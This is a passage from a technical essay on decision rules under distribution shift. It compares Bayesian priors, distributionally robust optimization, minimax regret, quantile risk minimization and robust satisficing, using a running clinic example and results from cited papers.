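Minimax regret has a least favorable distribution too, but it is a prior over rates instead of a single rate, because a learner who knew the rate would have no regret. If the adversary picks 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, the best answer is 0.20, and its average and worst-case regret are both 0.04. Grünwald and Dawid prove that their minimax theorems extend to this kind of regret.

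They also take no side in the dispute and describe their aim as mathematical unification. They warn that worst-case rules have problems of their own. For example, maximizing entropy can conflict with updating by Bayes' rule, and their generalization has the same problem.

### Implausible distributions and rare disasters

A Bayesian can object that the worst-case rule lets one end of an interval determine the answer. With the original loss, if the clinic raises the upper end of its set from 0.4 to 0.45, the answer moves to 0.45. Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 0.45 is only 6.5%, but the rule does not use that probability. It treats 0.2 and 0.4 as equally credible, although the sample favors 0.2.

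The usual reply is to choose the set more carefully, so that it contains only distributions the evidence supports. This excludes far-fetched distributions but does not answer the objection about those still in the set, because evidence rarely gives a sharp cutoff between distributions that belong in the set and those that don't.

Defenders of worst-case rules object that an average can hide a disaster. Suppose one triage system has a loss of 1 at every hospital, and another has a loss of 150 at one hospital in 200 and none at the rest. The second has an average loss of 0.75, so a Bayesian prefers it. The Bayesian can reply that if 150 is the right loss, the average already accounts for the disaster. If the disaster is worse than that, the loss should be set higher, which will raise the average.

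That is a good answer when the probability is reliable. Here the second system is better only if fewer than one hospital in 150 is the bad kind. A trial at 100 hospitals would probably not settle this. It would find no disaster 61% of the time if the true share were 0.5%, and 13% of the time if the share were 2%, at which the average loss would be 3. The prior has the most influence on the estimated probabilities of events for which the data provide the least evidence.

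But the worst-case rule would also reject the second system if the disaster struck one hospital in a billion. To avoid this, a user has to decide how improbable a disaster must be to leave it out of the set. Experts may find this yes-or-no judgment easier than giving an exact probability, but they can get it wrong too.

### Are people right to dislike unknown odds?

Ellsberg's second urn is a stronger argument for the worst-case rule than the two-color version. It holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion.

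| Bet | Wins on | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Red | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Black or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | Red or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Bet 1 wins on red, bet 2 on black, bet 3 on red or yellow, and bet 4 on black or yellow. He argued that a reasonable person may prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. No probabilities fit both preferences. The first requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires the opposite, because yellow wins both bets 3 and 4. Ranking the bets by their lowest possible chance of winning explains both preferences.

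In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences amount to a worst-case rule, using two axioms alongside standard ones such as transitivity and continuity. *Certainty-independence* requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same sure outcome. (The classical independence axiom requires this for mixing with any option.) *Uncertainty aversion* requires that someone who is indifferent between two options like a random choice between them at least as much as either one. In the urn, a bet on red or on yellow alone may have no chance of winning, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives a chance of 1/3 for every proportion. A person's preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors.

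The theorem shows that a worst-case rule can rank options consistently, but it gives no guidance on which set a developer should use. The set is whichever one makes the rule reproduce the person's preferences, and a Bayesian's prior is defined the same way.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) argues that these preferences stop looking reasonable once a choice has several stages. In one example, a person can first pay a fee to receive a prize if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow and, if it is not, choose between a bet on black and a bet on red. Without the fee, the possible plans are bets 1 and 2, so the person plans to choose black. With the fee, the possible plans are bets 3 and 4, so they plan to choose red. Someone who sticks to these plans chooses based on whether they paid a fee that they can no longer recover and that doesn't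 affect the remaining bet.

Such a person could drop the plan and apply the worst-case rule again once yellow is ruled out. The chance of black is then between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3, so they choose black whether or not they paid the fee. They now ignore the sunk cost, but someone who paid the fee has abandoned the plan they paid for. The infra-Bayesian update rule described earlier keeps to the plan instead.

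This objection is weaker against a model that a developer trains once and never updates, because the only decision is made at the start. It matters more for a system that updates on new data during use.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people dislike the unknown urn out of habit. Outside the laboratory, whoever offers a bet may have rigged it, so it is sensible to avoid unknown odds, and people carry this habit over to an urn that nobody has tampered with. If so, worst-case reasoning is well suited to shifts caused by an attacker, who does choose the worst case, and less suited to a change in the mix of patients. Their critique does not address minimax regret. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) grant that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

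### Minimizing a high quantile

A rule can also aim between the average and the worst case. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat the training environments and the new one as draws from a single distribution over environments. They then look for the model with the lowest risk level that holds in a share $\alpha$ of environments:

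$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_e\big[R_e(\theta)\le t\big]\ge\alpha.$$

Another rule is to minimize the $\alpha$-quantile of a model's risk across environments. With $\alpha=1$, this is the worst-case risk over all environments except those with zero probability. With $\alpha=0.5$, it is the median risk, and minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the average risk if the median and average are equal for every model.

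The clinic's problem shows how the criterion moves between the two rules as $\alpha$ changes. With the posterior from the uniform prior as the distribution over rates, the risk of any answer below 0.5 rises with the rate, so the best answer is the $\alpha$-quantile of the rate as long as that is below 0.5. The median gives 0.24, and $\alpha=0.9$ gives about 0.415. Above $\alpha\approx0.967$ the answer stays at 0.50. The worst-case answer of 0.40 corresponds to $\alpha=0.88$. A user who struggles to choose an interval might find it easier to say that the system should work at nine hospitals out of ten.

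In practice, a quantile must be estimated from only a few environments. Eastwood and colleagues compute the model's risk in each training environment, fit a smooth probability distribution to those risks, and minimize its $\alpha$-quantile. The distribution's tail extends past the highest observed risk, so the method allows for new environments that are worse than any in training.

They tested it on iWildCam, a task of recognizing 182 animal species in photographs from camera traps, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. These are the losses across the test cameras:

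| Method | Average | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.90$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The quantile method had the best result in every column, including the average, which ERM is supposed to minimize. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than the training ones. If they are harder, the assumption that all the cameras come from one distribution does not hold. On a set of molecules with more than 40,000 test environments, the results looked more like a trade-off. Setting $\alpha=0.99$ raised the average loss from 0.051 to 0.053 and cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16.

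When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the method starts to favor models whose risk is the same in every environment instead of interpolating, because the smooth curve has a longer tail when risks vary more between environments. In a test of this effect, models had to tell low digits from high ones when the digits were colored. In the two training environments, color predicts the class 80% and 90% of the time, and shape 75% of the time. In the test environment, color is right only 10% of the time. Group DRO reached 29.0% accuracy, hardly more than ERM's 27.9%, because color is the better guide in both training environments. The quantile method reached 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on gray digits. Without an initial period of ordinary training, it reached only 53.4%.

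However, a quantile objective with $\alpha=0.9$ is the same whether the worst tenth of environments are slightly worse than the rest or catastrophic. In the triage example, a 99% quantile would favor the system that fails disastrously at one hospital in 200. The superquantile avoids this problem by averaging the risks beyond the quantile, and Eastwood and colleagues relate it to DRO.

### Regret when the data may be worthless

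So far the clinic has chosen its answer after seeing the tests. It could instead choose a rule beforehand, with one answer for each possible number of positives. If it minimizes the worst risk over all rates, the best rule is to answer 0.50 whatever the tests show. At a rate of 0.5, any departure from 0.50 raises the risk above 0.25, so every other rule has a higher worst-case risk.

Minimax regret does use the data. With $x$ positives among $n$ patients, the rule is

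$$q=\frac{x+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n},$$

and its expected regret is $1/\big(4(1+\sqrt n)^2\big)$ at every rate. For two positives in ten the answer is 0.27, close to the 0.25 from a uniform prior. The rule is itself Bayesian, with a prior worth $\sqrt n$ imaginary patients, half of them positive. That is about three patients when $n=10$ and 100 when $n=10{,}000$. A Bayesian would find this odd, since a belief about the infection shouldn't depend on how many tests the clinic plans to run.

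Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study a harder problem of this type, in which the quality of the data is unknown. A learner wants to know which of two equally likely states is true and receives $n$ independent signals. Each signal is right with the same probability, which could be anything from 50% (useless) to 100%. Regret is the expected squared difference between the learner's belief and the belief of an expert who knows how accurate the signals are. Che, Li and Luo reject the plain worst-case rule for the same reason as in the clinic example, because a learner following it would assume the signals are useless and ignore them.

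With one signal, the least favorable case is an even chance that the signal is useless or perfect. The learner should then believe the signal with 75% confidence, which gives a regret of 0.0625 in either case. With many signals, the adversary makes them all useless with a probability of about 52%. The rest of the time, their accuracy is about $0.5+0.8/\sqrt n$, or 50.8% for 10,000 signals. If the signals were much more accurate than this, together they would reveal the truth to the learner. If they were much less accurate, even the expert would learn nothing from them, so the learner would have no regret.

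The adversary's choice gets weaker as the sample grows, so the worst-case regret stays above zero even with unlimited data. Che and colleagues prove that, given conditions on the possible sources, the $1/\sqrt n$ rate holds for any finite set of signals and any loss that rewards honest probabilities, including squared error.

A real source's accuracy doesn't fall as someone collects more data from it. With accuracy fixed at any level above 50%, the same cautious learner does find the truth, but slowly. Its squared error shrinks like $e^{-C\sqrt n}$, where $C$ depends on the accuracy, while the expert's shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-cn}$ for some constant $c$. Quadrupling the number of signals doubles the learner's exponent and quadruples the expert's. In large samples the learner is almost always too cautious, but in small ones it can also be overconfident.

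### Shifts that leave the best decision unchanged

The distinction between risk and regret also matters after a model is in use. Suppose a hospital measures error by squared loss and plans for stays of five days, the average. If the variance of stays rises from 4 to 9 and the average doesn't change, the risk more than doubles, but five days is still the best plan. If instead the average rises to six and the variance falls to 2, the risk drops from 4 to 3, even though the best plan is now six days.

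Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, build a test around this. It raises an alarm when the regret of the current decision under the new distribution exceeds a tolerance. They assume that the form of the objective is known but not how the decision maker weighs its parts, such as cost against speed. The test has three steps:

1. Infer the weights that would make the current decision the best one on the old data.
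2. Use half of the new data to find the best decision under those weights.
3. Compare that decision with the current one on the other half.

In one experiment, shop managers divide shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories, and each image from a fashion dataset represents one unit of demand. Changing the kinds of clothing but not the share of each group does not change the best division. At the largest reported shift of this kind, two tests for any change in the images raised an alarm in all 50 trials, while the regret test did so in 6%. A second shift changed the best division but hardly affected the cost of the current one. The regret test raised an alarm in 68% of trials for this shift, compared with 4% for a test that tracks risk. For a milder version of the shift, the regret test raised an alarm in only 14% of trials.

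Zheng and colleagues also applied the regret test to the zones that Atlanta's police used from December 2011 to March 2019. It first raised an alarm in June 2016, while a test for distributional change raised one at every monitoring time. The zones that replaced the old ones in 2019 reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%, which shows that a better plan existed by then, but not that 2016 was the right time to look for one. The regret test also depends on having the right objective. If several sets of weights explain the old decision but lead to different conclusions about the new one, more data from the new population will not resolve the difference.

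## Whether more data closes the gap

With two positives in ten tests, the clinic's Bayesian answer was 0.25, and the worst-case answer over rates from 0 to 0.4 was 0.40. Suppose the clinic now tests 1,000 patients and finds 200 positives. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian answer falls to $201/1002\approx0.2006$, almost the same as ERM's 0.20. The worst-case answer is still 0.40, because the set of rates hasn't changed.

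If the next patient comes from the same population as the first 1,000, the extra tests have removed most of the sampling error, and answering 0.40 adds a regret of 0.04 for no benefit. But if the next patient comes from a population where the rate is 0.4, the extra tests have made the Bayesian answer worse, raising its regret from 0.0225 to 0.0398.

### A prior on the shift

The Bayesian reply is to include the shift in the prior. Suppose the clinic assigns a 70% probability to no change and a 30% probability to a new rate of 0.4. With 1,000 tests, the answer is

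$$0.7\times0.2006+0.3\times0.4\approx0.26,$$

and it stays at 0.26 however many more tests arrive from the old population. The table compares the rules when a fifth of the tests are positive. It also includes a worst-case rule that guards only against the rates in a 95% confidence interval, which narrows as data accumulate.

| Rule | 10 tests | 1,000 tests | Unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
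| Uniform prior, no shift | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Worst case over the 95% interval | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Prior with a 30% chance of shift | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Worst case, 0 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Bayesian and worst-case families each have a version that treats only sampling error and a version that also allows for shift. Only the first kind converges to ERM as the amount of data grows.

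The 30% chance of a shift can't be estimated from the 1,000 tests, because they all describe the old population. It has to come from judgment or from records of earlier shifts, as in a hierarchical model of hospitals. It needn't be very accurate, though. If the only possible rates are 0.2 and 0.4, an answer of 0.26 has a lower expected loss than both 0.20 and 0.40 whenever the true chance of a shift is between 15% and 65%.

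If 8 of the first 20 patients from the new population test positive, the probability of a shift rises from 30% to 78%, and the answer rises to 0.36.

### What learning removes and what it leaves

A Bayesian model can be wrong about the parameter $w$ or about the distribution $P_w$ that goes with each parameter. In *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim give the adversary a separate ball for each kind of error. One ball contains reweightings $\eta$ of the posterior, and the others contain alternatives to each $P_w$:

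$$V(\varepsilon,\delta)=\max_{\eta:\,D_\varphi(\eta,\,p(w\mid D))\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{w\sim\eta}\Big[\max_{P:\,D_\varphi(P,P_w)\le\delta}R_P(\theta)\Big].$$

As in Bayesian DRO, the inner worst case for a small radius and a smooth divergence is about $\mu_w+c\sqrt\delta\,\sigma_w$, the mean loss under $P_w$ plus a multiple of its standard deviation, with $c=\sqrt{2/\varphi''(1)}$. Reweighting the posterior then adds about $c\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the posterior standard deviation of that quantity. Dropping the terms that are small compared with the rest leaves

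$$V(\varepsilon,\delta)\approx\underbrace{\mathbb E_{w\mid D}[\mu_w]}_{\text{expected cost}}+\sqrt\delta\,\underbrace{c\,\mathbb E_{w\mid D}[\sigma_w]}_{\text{likelihood sensitivity}}+\sqrt\varepsilon\,\underbrace{c\,\mathrm{sd}_{w\mid D}(\mu_w)}_{\text{posterior sensitivity}}.$$

Posterior sensitivity measures how much the expected cost varies across plausible parameters, so it vanishes as the posterior concentrates on a single parameter. Likelihood sensitivity usually remains even then, because it measures how much the cost varies when the parameter is known.

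The clinic calculation uses an answer of 0.20, a uniform prior and the chi-square divergence, for which $c=1$. Increasing the number of tests from ten to 1,000 reduces the posterior sensitivity from 0.072 to 0.008, but reduces the likelihood sensitivity only from 0.246 to 0.240.

Gotoh and colleagues apply the formulas to a seller who must set a price $p$. Demand is Gaussian with mean $a+bp$ and a known standard deviation of 3. The posterior means of $a$ and $b$ are 5 and −0.5, so the expected revenue is $p(5-0.5p)$, which peaks at \$12.50 when the price is \$5. With their choice of divergence, $c=\sqrt2$, and the sensitivities are

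$$\text{posterior: }\sqrt2\,p\,\mathrm{sd}(a+bp),\qquad\text{likelihood: }\sqrt2\times3\,p.$$

The posteriors compared have zero, a quarter, one and two times a baseline variance. At any fixed price, cutting the variance to a quarter of the baseline halves the posterior sensitivity, and cutting it to zero removes it. The likelihood sensitivity at \$5 is 21.2 in all four cases, though it would vary somewhat if the seller also had to learn the standard deviation of demand. When the posterior variance is twice the baseline, a robust price greatly reduces the posterior sensitivity with little loss of expected revenue. A robust price has less benefit when the variance is small.

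Even a seller who knows $a$ and $b$ exactly will charge less than \$5 if $\delta$ stays fixed. With $\delta=0.01$, the approximation gives a price of \$4.58 and an expected revenue of \$12.41. If the model is right, the lower price reduces expected revenue by 9 cents.

The two sensitivities don't correspond exactly to sampling error and shift. If the new population has a different $w$ and the posterior has already concentrated on the old value, reweighting the posterior cannot recover the new value, however large $\varepsilon$ is. Only the balls around $P_w$ can then cover the change, so a user who expects the parameters to shift has to allow for it in those balls or in the prior.

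### Shrinking and fixed radii

The choice of DRO radius also depends on which gap the user wants to cover. For reweighting balls, Duchi and Namkoong distinguish a radius proportional to $1/n$, for good performance on the training population, from a fixed radius, for robustness to shift.

The chi-square penalty is $\sqrt{\varepsilon V}$, where $V$ is the variance of the losses. Setting $\varepsilon=1.645^2/n$ gives the usual one-sided 95% confidence bound for a given model's risk. The table shows what a ball of this size covers when $V=0.125$, as in the four-patient example.

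| Radius | Added to the average loss | Largest share a 10% group can reach |
|---|---|---|
| $1.645^2/n$ with $n=100$ | 0.058 | 14.9% |
| $1.645^2/n$ with $n=10{,}000$ | 0.006 | 10.5% |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.112 | 19.5% |

With 10,000 patients, the shrinking ball gives a tight bound on the risk in the training population but almost no protection against a change in the mix of patients.

A fixed radius can make learning slower. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences for which $\varphi(s)$ grows like $s^k$, with $k>1$. The worst-case risk of the fitted model approaches the lowest attainable worst-case risk at a rate of

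$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method can achieve a better rate in general. For the chi-square divergence, $k=2$ and the rate is the usual $1/\sqrt n$. For $k=1.5$ it is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four. A smaller $k$ lets the adversary put very large weights on rare cases, whose losses are hard to estimate. More data does close a gap here, but it is the gap between the fitted model and the best robust model for the chosen ball.

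The training sample can't determine a fixed radius for a future shift, so Duchi and Namkoong suggest a heuristic. The user splits the data into deliberately different validation sets, for instance by outcome, and chooses a radius that works well across them. This assumes that the differences within the data resemble the future shift.

For Wasserstein balls, most of the theory concerns how fast the radius can shrink. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compares several rules, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of a case:

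| What the radius must ensure | Radius | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The ball contains the training population | $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$ | Any sample size |
| The ball contains some distribution that shares an optimal model with the training population | $1/\sqrt n$ | Large samples, fixed $d$ |
| The worst-case risk bounds every model's true risk, up to a remainder of about $1/n$ | About $1/\sqrt n$ | Any sample size, under conditions on the loss and the data |

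Under the first rule, halving the radius in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many cases. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that covering the true distribution is sufficient but not necessary for a valid bound. The Wasserstein distance is the largest difference between the averages of any one function under two distributions, among functions with a slope of at most 1. In high dimensions, the sample average of some such function is far from its true average, but that function may be unrelated to the loss of any model under consideration. Gao's rule controls only the losses of those models, which makes DRO less conservative about sampling error but also leaves less room in the ball for shift.

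### When no adjustment beats ordinary training

A valid bound on a model's risk doesn't make the model better. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, asks whether adding a penalty or an ambiguity set to ERM can lower the regret when there is no shift. In large samples the answer is no, under these conditions:

- The problem is smooth near the best model, and the number of parameters stays fixed as $n$ grows.
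- The size of the adjustment, $\lambda$, goes to zero as $n$ grows.
- A small adjustment moves the solution in proportion to $\lambda$, in a direction that affects the risk.

The regret of a fitted model is random because the sample is random, so Lam compares whole distributions of regret using second-order stochastic dominance. A random regret $A$ is at least as good as $B$ by this criterion if

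$$\mathbb E\,u(A)\le\mathbb E\,u(B)\quad\text{for every nondecreasing convex function }u.$$

In other words, $A$ is at least as good as $B$ for everyone who prefers less regret and doesn't like added variability. A regret of 0.02 on every sample is better than an even chance of 0.01 or 0.04. It is not comparable with an even chance of 0 or 0.03, which has a lower mean but a higher maximum. Equivalently, $B$ has the same distribution as $A$ plus a non-negative amount plus noise that has mean zero given the sum of the first two.

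The clinic's shrinking interval shows why the theorem holds. In large samples, the observed rate is about $p+sY/\sqrt n$, where $s=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $Y$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The upper end of the interval adds $as/\sqrt n$, with $a=1.96$. Multiplying the regret of that answer by $n$ gives

$$s^2(Y+a)^2=\underbrace{s^2Y^2}_{\text{ERM}}+\underbrace{s^2a^2}_{\text{never negative}}+\underbrace{2as^2Y}_{\text{noise}}.$$

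The noise averages to zero for any given value of the first term, because $Y$ and $-Y$ are equally likely. The adjustment therefore adds regret and variability. The average regret is $1+a^2\approx4.8$ times that of ERM. With 1,000 tests and a rate of 0.2, it is 0.00077 instead of 0.00016.

An adjustment $\lambda$ that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ does not change the leading term of the regret, and one that shrinks more slowly eventually outweighs the sampling error. For reweighting balls of radius $\varepsilon$, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ plays the role of $\lambda$. A radius proportional to $1/n$ gives a valid confidence bound, but $\sqrt\varepsilon$ then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which is just slow enough to make the model measurably worse.

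Lam proves versions of the result for regularization, reweighting balls and, with convex losses, Wasserstein balls. Minimizing the posterior expected cost performs the same, to leading order, as plugging in a standard parameter estimate, and adding a vanishing penalty doesn't help there either.

This seems to contradict the result that a well-chosen ridge penalty always lowers the expected error of a linear regression. Lam answers that the gain is too small to affect the comparison. The regret is of order $1/n$, and a penalty of order $1/n$ lowers its mean by order $1/n^2$ but adds variability of order $1/n^{3/2}$.

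DRO's defenders can also reply that low regret is not the only goal. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish excess risk, which is the regret of the chosen model, from out-of-sample disappointment, which is how far the model's true risk exceeds the risk estimated from the sample. Lam's theorem is about excess risk, while DRO's classic guarantee is about out-of-sample disappointment. Lam accepts that in high-stakes work a reliable upper estimate of risk may matter more than low regret.

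The theorem doesn't cover several common situations:

- In small samples, some methods do better than ERM. Lam cites inventory problems in which one alternative wins for every sample size and parameter value.
- When the number of parameters is large relative to $n$, penalties such as the lasso can help if only a few parameters matter. This also leaves out most neural networks.
- When the loss isn't smooth, ERM's regret may shrink only like $1/\sqrt n$. A chi-square ball improves this to $1/n$ in certain examples.

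The theorem also measures regret only in the population that produced the data, so it offers no guidance on handling a real shift. Nor does it cover a set that stays fixed as data accumulate. The fixed interval from 0 to 0.4 loses to ERM if the clinic's rate stays at 0.2, with a regret of 0.04 against nearly zero. If the rate moves to 0.4, ERM has a regret of about 0.04 and the fixed interval has nearly zero.

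### Bounds on risk in a shifted population

Until recently, most theory for DRO bounded the risk in the training population or the worst risk in the ball, but not the risk in a particular new population. Li and colleagues, whose bound for ERM grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance, prove bounds on the risk in a new population for DRO and for a newer method, robust satisficing. A first version of their comparison appeared in 2025 as *Statistical Properties of Robust Optimization under Distribution Shifts*.

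Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, has no ambiguity set. The user accepts a training loss up to a target $\tau$, which exceeds the lowest attainable training loss by a slack $\gamma$. The method then finds the model whose risk rises most slowly beyond the target as the distribution moves away from the data:

$$\min_{\theta,\,k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_P(\theta)\le\tau+k\,d_W(P,\hat P_n)\ \text{ for every }P.$$

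The model's fragility is the smallest possible $k$. In the clinic with an observed rate of 0.2, the lowest training loss is 0.16. A slack of 0.01 allows answers up to 0.30, and of these, 0.30 has the lowest fragility, 0.4. The risk is then at most $0.17+0.4\,|p-0.2|$ at every rate $p$. ERM's answer of 0.20 has a lower risk at $p=0.2$, but its risk rises by 0.6 per unit of $p$.

Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance between the training population $P$ and the new population $Q$, and let $R_P^*$ be the lowest attainable risk under $P$. If the cases and losses are bounded and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then with high probability

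$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ERM:}\quad &R_Q(\hat\theta)\le R_P^*+L\,d+O(1/\sqrt n)\\
\text{DRO:}\quad &R_Q(\hat\theta)\le R_P^*+L\max(d-\varepsilon,0)+\Lambda_\varepsilon+O(1/\sqrt n)\\
\text{Robust satisficing:}\quad &R_Q(\hat\theta)\le R_P^*+k\,d+\gamma+O(1/\sqrt n).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ is the worst-case risk of the best model under $P$, taken over a ball around $P$, minus that model's ordinary risk. More data shrinks only the last term in each bound. DRO reduces the distance that enters its bound, and robust satisficing reduces the harm per unit of distance, since $k$ never exceeds $L$. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) gave an earlier bound for robust satisficing, but its statistical error shrank very slowly in high dimensions, and more slack could only worsen the bound.

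DRO's bound is lower than ERM's only if $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ is less than $L$ times the part of the distance that the ball covers. This condition can fail, as in an example from Li and colleagues where every training case is $z=1$, the loss is $|1-\theta z|$, and $\theta$ must be between 0 and 1. The worst-case risk is $1-\theta+\varepsilon\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta=1$ for every radius $\varepsilon$ below 1, so DRO and ERM choose the same model. Robust satisficing with a slack of 0.6 chooses $\theta=0.4$. Its loss is 0.2 if the new cases are all at $z=3$, compared with 2 for DRO and ERM, but 0.6 if they are still at $z=1$, where DRO and ERM have no loss.

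Which method has the better bound depends on what the user knows about the shift. If the user knows its size but not its direction, DRO can use that size as its radius, which removes the shift term. Robust satisficing with a target set from the same information has slack about equal to DRO's price of robustness, but its bound keeps the extra term $k\,d$. If the user knows the direction but has to guess the size, robust satisficing can have the lower bound when the guess is far too small. For example, if the fragility is $L/2$, this happens when the guess is below half the true distance.

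Li and colleagues tested this on an inventory problem with two products, each with an average demand of 50. Unsold units cost 1, and shortages cost 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. When the size of the shift was known and its direction was drawn at random 500 times, DRO had lower losses overall than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM. DRO ordered more of the second product, which helped if demand for that product rose but could hurt if demand rose mainly for the first. The ball in this test contained only Gaussian distributions with the original covariance. An unrestricted Wasserstein ball would have given the same orders as ERM.

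They also simulated ten stores that can order stock in advance or pay 30 per unit for emergency orders. The methods were given the direction in which demand would rise, but the size of the rise had to be guessed. When the guess was much too small, both robust methods cost less than ERM, and robust satisficing cost the least. When the guess was too large, the result depended on the price of advance orders. At 5 per unit, DRO's advance orders were so large that it cost far more than ERM. At 20 per unit, its advance orders were smaller, and it could do better than robust satisficing.

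## When the prior or the ambiguity set is wrong

In the simulated stores, DRO could cost far more than ERM when the user overestimated the shift. Bayesian methods carry a similar risk if the prior or likelihood is wrong, but they fail differently. A wrong prior or likelihood can spoil a model's predictions in places where nothing in the training data indicated a problem, while a wrong ambiguity set can make DRO's guarantee either false or true but useless.

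### Weights that the training data never test

The factorization argument for ignoring covariate shift requires only that the prior not rule out the truth, which is a weak safeguard for a neural network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled the posteriors of neural networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate form of MCMC that takes a great deal of computation. Their most striking example uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian network was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. On unaltered photographs, the Bayesian network was ahead by more than 5%.

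The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, where the corner pixels are black in every training image:

1. A black pixel has the value 0, so the network multiplies that pixel's weight by 0, and the weight has no effect on any training prediction.
2. The likelihood is then the same for every value of the weight. If the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior.
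3. Each network drawn from the posterior therefore has a random value for this weight.
4. When noise brightens the corners of a new image, each sampled network multiplies the new brightness by its random weights and passes the result on to the next layer.

Ordinary training maximizes the posterior. A Gaussian prior peaks at zero, so it acts as a penalty that pushes a weight to zero when the training data don't constrain it. The trained network's output therefore doesn't depend on the corners.

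Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't cancel the random contributions, because the network isn't linear. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,z)$ and $z=-1$, so the neuron is off. If 100 corner pixels brighten from 0 to 0.5, and their weights are independent standard Gaussians, they add a random number to $z$ with mean zero and standard deviation $0.5\times\sqrt{100}=5$. The neuron's average output is now about 1.5 instead of 0. In Bayesian linear regression, the additions do average out, and the mean prediction matches that of the single best-fitting model.

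The problem extends beyond black pixels to any weighted sum of the inputs that is constant across the training data, because the matching combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, this happens when the sum is constant across all small patches of the training images. Noise tends to break such regularities, while rotating or rescaling an image tends to preserve them, and Bayesian networks do worse on the shifts that break them. On images with added fog or altered brightness, one convolutional Bayesian network for MNIST did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

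Better computation would not help, since the fault lies in the posterior itself. Approximations that need less computation often avoid this fault because they stay close to ordinary training. A deep ensemble, for instance, averages predictions from several peaks of the posterior. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested nine approximations on networks that identify sleep stages in recordings from mice, then applied the networks to five cohorts with a different genotype, laboratory or species. With one of their two architectures, an ensemble of ten raised the F1 score, averaged over sleep stages, from 76.0 to 82.1 on the shifted cohorts, but only from 89.7 to 91.7 on familiar data. Most of the other methods also helped, though four of the five cohorts had only four to eight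 recordings each. Most of the nine methods start from an ordinary trained network, so their success is weak evidence that the exact posterior would do well.

### Priors that take account of the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that is narrow in the directions the data don't test. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, each neuron's first-layer weights get the prior

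$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance 4, the weights have prior variance $4\alpha+\epsilon$. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the weights stay near zero.

This prior made the Bayesian networks roughly competitive with ensembles in two of the settings, but the one for CIFAR-10 still lost to a single ordinary network on photographs with altered contrast. For convolutional networks on MNIST it did little by itself. A second prior, which constrains the sum of a filter's weights, helped substantially there. (If the weights sum to zero, brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves the filter's output unchanged.)

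A prior that favors small weights in directions with little input variance encodes the assumption that those directions matter less. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that Zellner's g-prior (1986) does the opposite and allows larger weights in those directions. The g-prior makes sense when informative features are measured in very different units, but in photographs, directions with little variance probably carry little information.

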